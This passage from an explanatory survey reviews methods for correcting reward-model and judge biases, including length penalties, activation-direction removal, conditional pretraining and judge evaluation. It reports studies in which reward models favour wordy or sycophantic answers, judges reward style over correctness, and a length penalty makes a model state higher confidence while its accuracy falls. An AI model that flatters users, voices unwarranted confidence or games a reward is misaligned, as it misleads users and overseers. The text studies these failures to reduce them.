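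A method for correcting reward scores, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many prompts and subtracts that curve from the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues retested it on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

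But that correlation is a doubtful target because it pools answers to different prompts, whose reward scores aren't comparable. In practice, a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all ended up penalising length, three of them more strongly than they had originally favoured or penalised it. On school mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. One reward model's picks became 3.6 points less accurate.

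*One Bias After Another* instead corrects the reward model's internal activity. Its authors average the activity for wordy correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct ones, and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction **p**. They then remove that direction from the activity **h** of any new answer:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

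The correction reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction also worked for expressions of uncertainty. Without it, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

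*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects finished reward models. It covers five features of style, including length, exclamation marks and bold type.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

A correction can remove one bias and strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning with a length penalty:

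$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

As the penalty weight λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, even though accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice exam would have seen nothing wrong. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in trivia accuracy.

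The covariance formula for preference training explains how this can happen. When optimisation is weak, a length penalty changes the average of any other trait *g* by about

$$-\frac{\lambda'}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}(g,\, \text{length})$$

where λ′ is the penalty per token. Hedging takes words, so shorter answers tend to sound more confident. The covariance is then negative, and the penalty raises confidence. Agreement might rise for the same reason. In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

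Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a real correction from one that moves the bias or overshoots. This holds even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the outcome also depends on which language model the reward will train. They recommend testing the corrected reward by training a model on it briefly or using it to pick the best of several answers, with at least two starting models from different families. Testers should then measure length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness, and report whether the correction shrank the spread of the rewards. A smaller spread has the same effect as raising β, so a bias might fall only because training became weaker. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed provided all the evidence needed to show success.

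### Changing the pretraining text

If the test finds an excess in the base model, the most direct remedy is to change its training data. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this on models of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In the most successful version, *conditional training*, a program scored every sentence of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of sentence, and the researchers then started its output with the "good" marker.

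For offensive language, conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Dropping low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Introducing the markers later in training was less effective. For leaks of personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 when they began halfway through training and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Conditional training also made the text somewhat less varied, weakened results on a coding benchmark and required computation to score the whole corpus. The same program scored both the training text and the output, so these results would not reveal problems that the program fails to detect.

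Later work supports teaching over deleting. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests after some further, harmless training on mathematics:

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text plus careful rewrites of unsafe text | 33.6 |
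| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| The same plus moral explanations | 20.0 |

Keeping only the safest text made the result worse, probably because the model's training had never included the kind of material it was supposed to handle. Tagging unsafe passages during pretraining reduced the rate to about 8%, while adding the tag only in fine-tuning left it at about 30%. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models in an artificial medical world could work out harmful answers from entirely safe text. Removing everything related to harm prevented this, but the models also lost much of their general ability.

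None of these experiments targeted fluency, confident wording or deference. Conditional training could probably handle some aspects of style, since a program can score a sentence for padding or jargon. Deference is harder because it depends on how an answer relates to somebody else's claim, which a score for one sentence can't capture. Current practice doesn't seem to address deference either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and places the rest of the safety work in post-training.

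### Choosing another base model

Most developers can't afford to repeat pretraining, but they can choose among existing base models. Testing the candidates takes little computation, and exhaustive token search is quick for one-word answers. No base is neutral, so Christian and colleagues describe the choice of base as one of values as well as performance.

A reward model from a different family is less likely to share the language model's leanings, so it might correct them. But in experiments by Malik and colleagues, a reward model from the same lineage produced much better training results. Switching families to remove a shared taste could therefore do more harm, by reducing the model's ability, than the taste itself does.

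### Changing the labels or the objective

More preference data closed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap with Qwen. Christian and colleagues tested only agency and communion, and they warn that correcting many values at once may take more data. Extra labels can't correct a taste the raters share, such as a preference for typical text. Removing suspicious examples isn't reliable either, as Blank and colleagues found with sycophancy.

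Training data meant to correct a bias can overcorrect it. In *One Bias After Another*, the newer reward models that penalised padding sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

Other methods change what the reward model learns from the same labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the internal representation of an answer into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't, which made rewards much less sensitive to length and sycophancy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested a related method on labels deliberately contaminated with a flattering phrase, which is a much easier target than a taste nobody has identified.

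A developer can also make the reward a weighted sum of named behaviours, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does. In that study, Gemma labelled answers according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because the weight is visible, a developer can replace it with a penalty, which substantially reduced the difference between ratings of the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. Shapira and colleagues' penalty, which keeps preference training from increasing agreement with false claims, also works at this stage. These methods can adjust only the behaviours that somebody has thought to name or detect.

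### Correcting the judge

Corrections to a judge are quick to apply, but they don't change the language model unless the judge's verdicts are used in training. These corrections matter because developers use judges to decide whether the other remedies worked. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) had four judges rate answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict. Across the models tested, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with the style score, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

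Feuer and colleagues then altered every answer of one strong model and recorded how far its overall score fell:

| Change to the answers | Fall in score (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the wrong fact changes one statement while sarcasm changes the whole answer, and heavy compression may remove useful content. Even so, a 13% loss for an important error is small. The judges were told to consider correctness, so instructions alone didn't solve the problem. Feuer and colleagues built a benchmark of 152,380 questions with known answers to use alongside judges. Style can't raise scores on such questions, but they don't cover requests with no single right answer.

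### Cues that carry information

The main risk in all these corrections is overcorrecting, because fluency, detail and credible sources often do accompany good answers. Suppose the longer of two answers is better 60% of the time, with nothing else known about them (again an invented figure). The correct weight for length is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 in log-odds. A judge that uses a weight of 1 relies on length too much, but a weight of zero would discard real evidence.

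How much weight a cue deserves depends on what else the judge can check. A professor's endorsement of a proof should influence someone who can't follow it much more than someone who has verified every step. Test pairs with identical content show whether a model uses a cue when it shouldn't need to. They don't measure how useful the cue is on ordinary answers, where the weight that looks best on these pairs may be too low.

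*One Bias After Another* contains direct evidence that correcting a bias can remove information. Removing the directions for stated confidence roughly doubled the correlation between confidence and correctness in one Qwen-based reward model, from 0.18 to 0.39. In a Llama-based reward model, the same correction reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength version left it unchanged. No strength worked well for sycophancy, because making reward models follow users' wrong suggestions less often had side effects, such as making them follow correct suggestions less often too.
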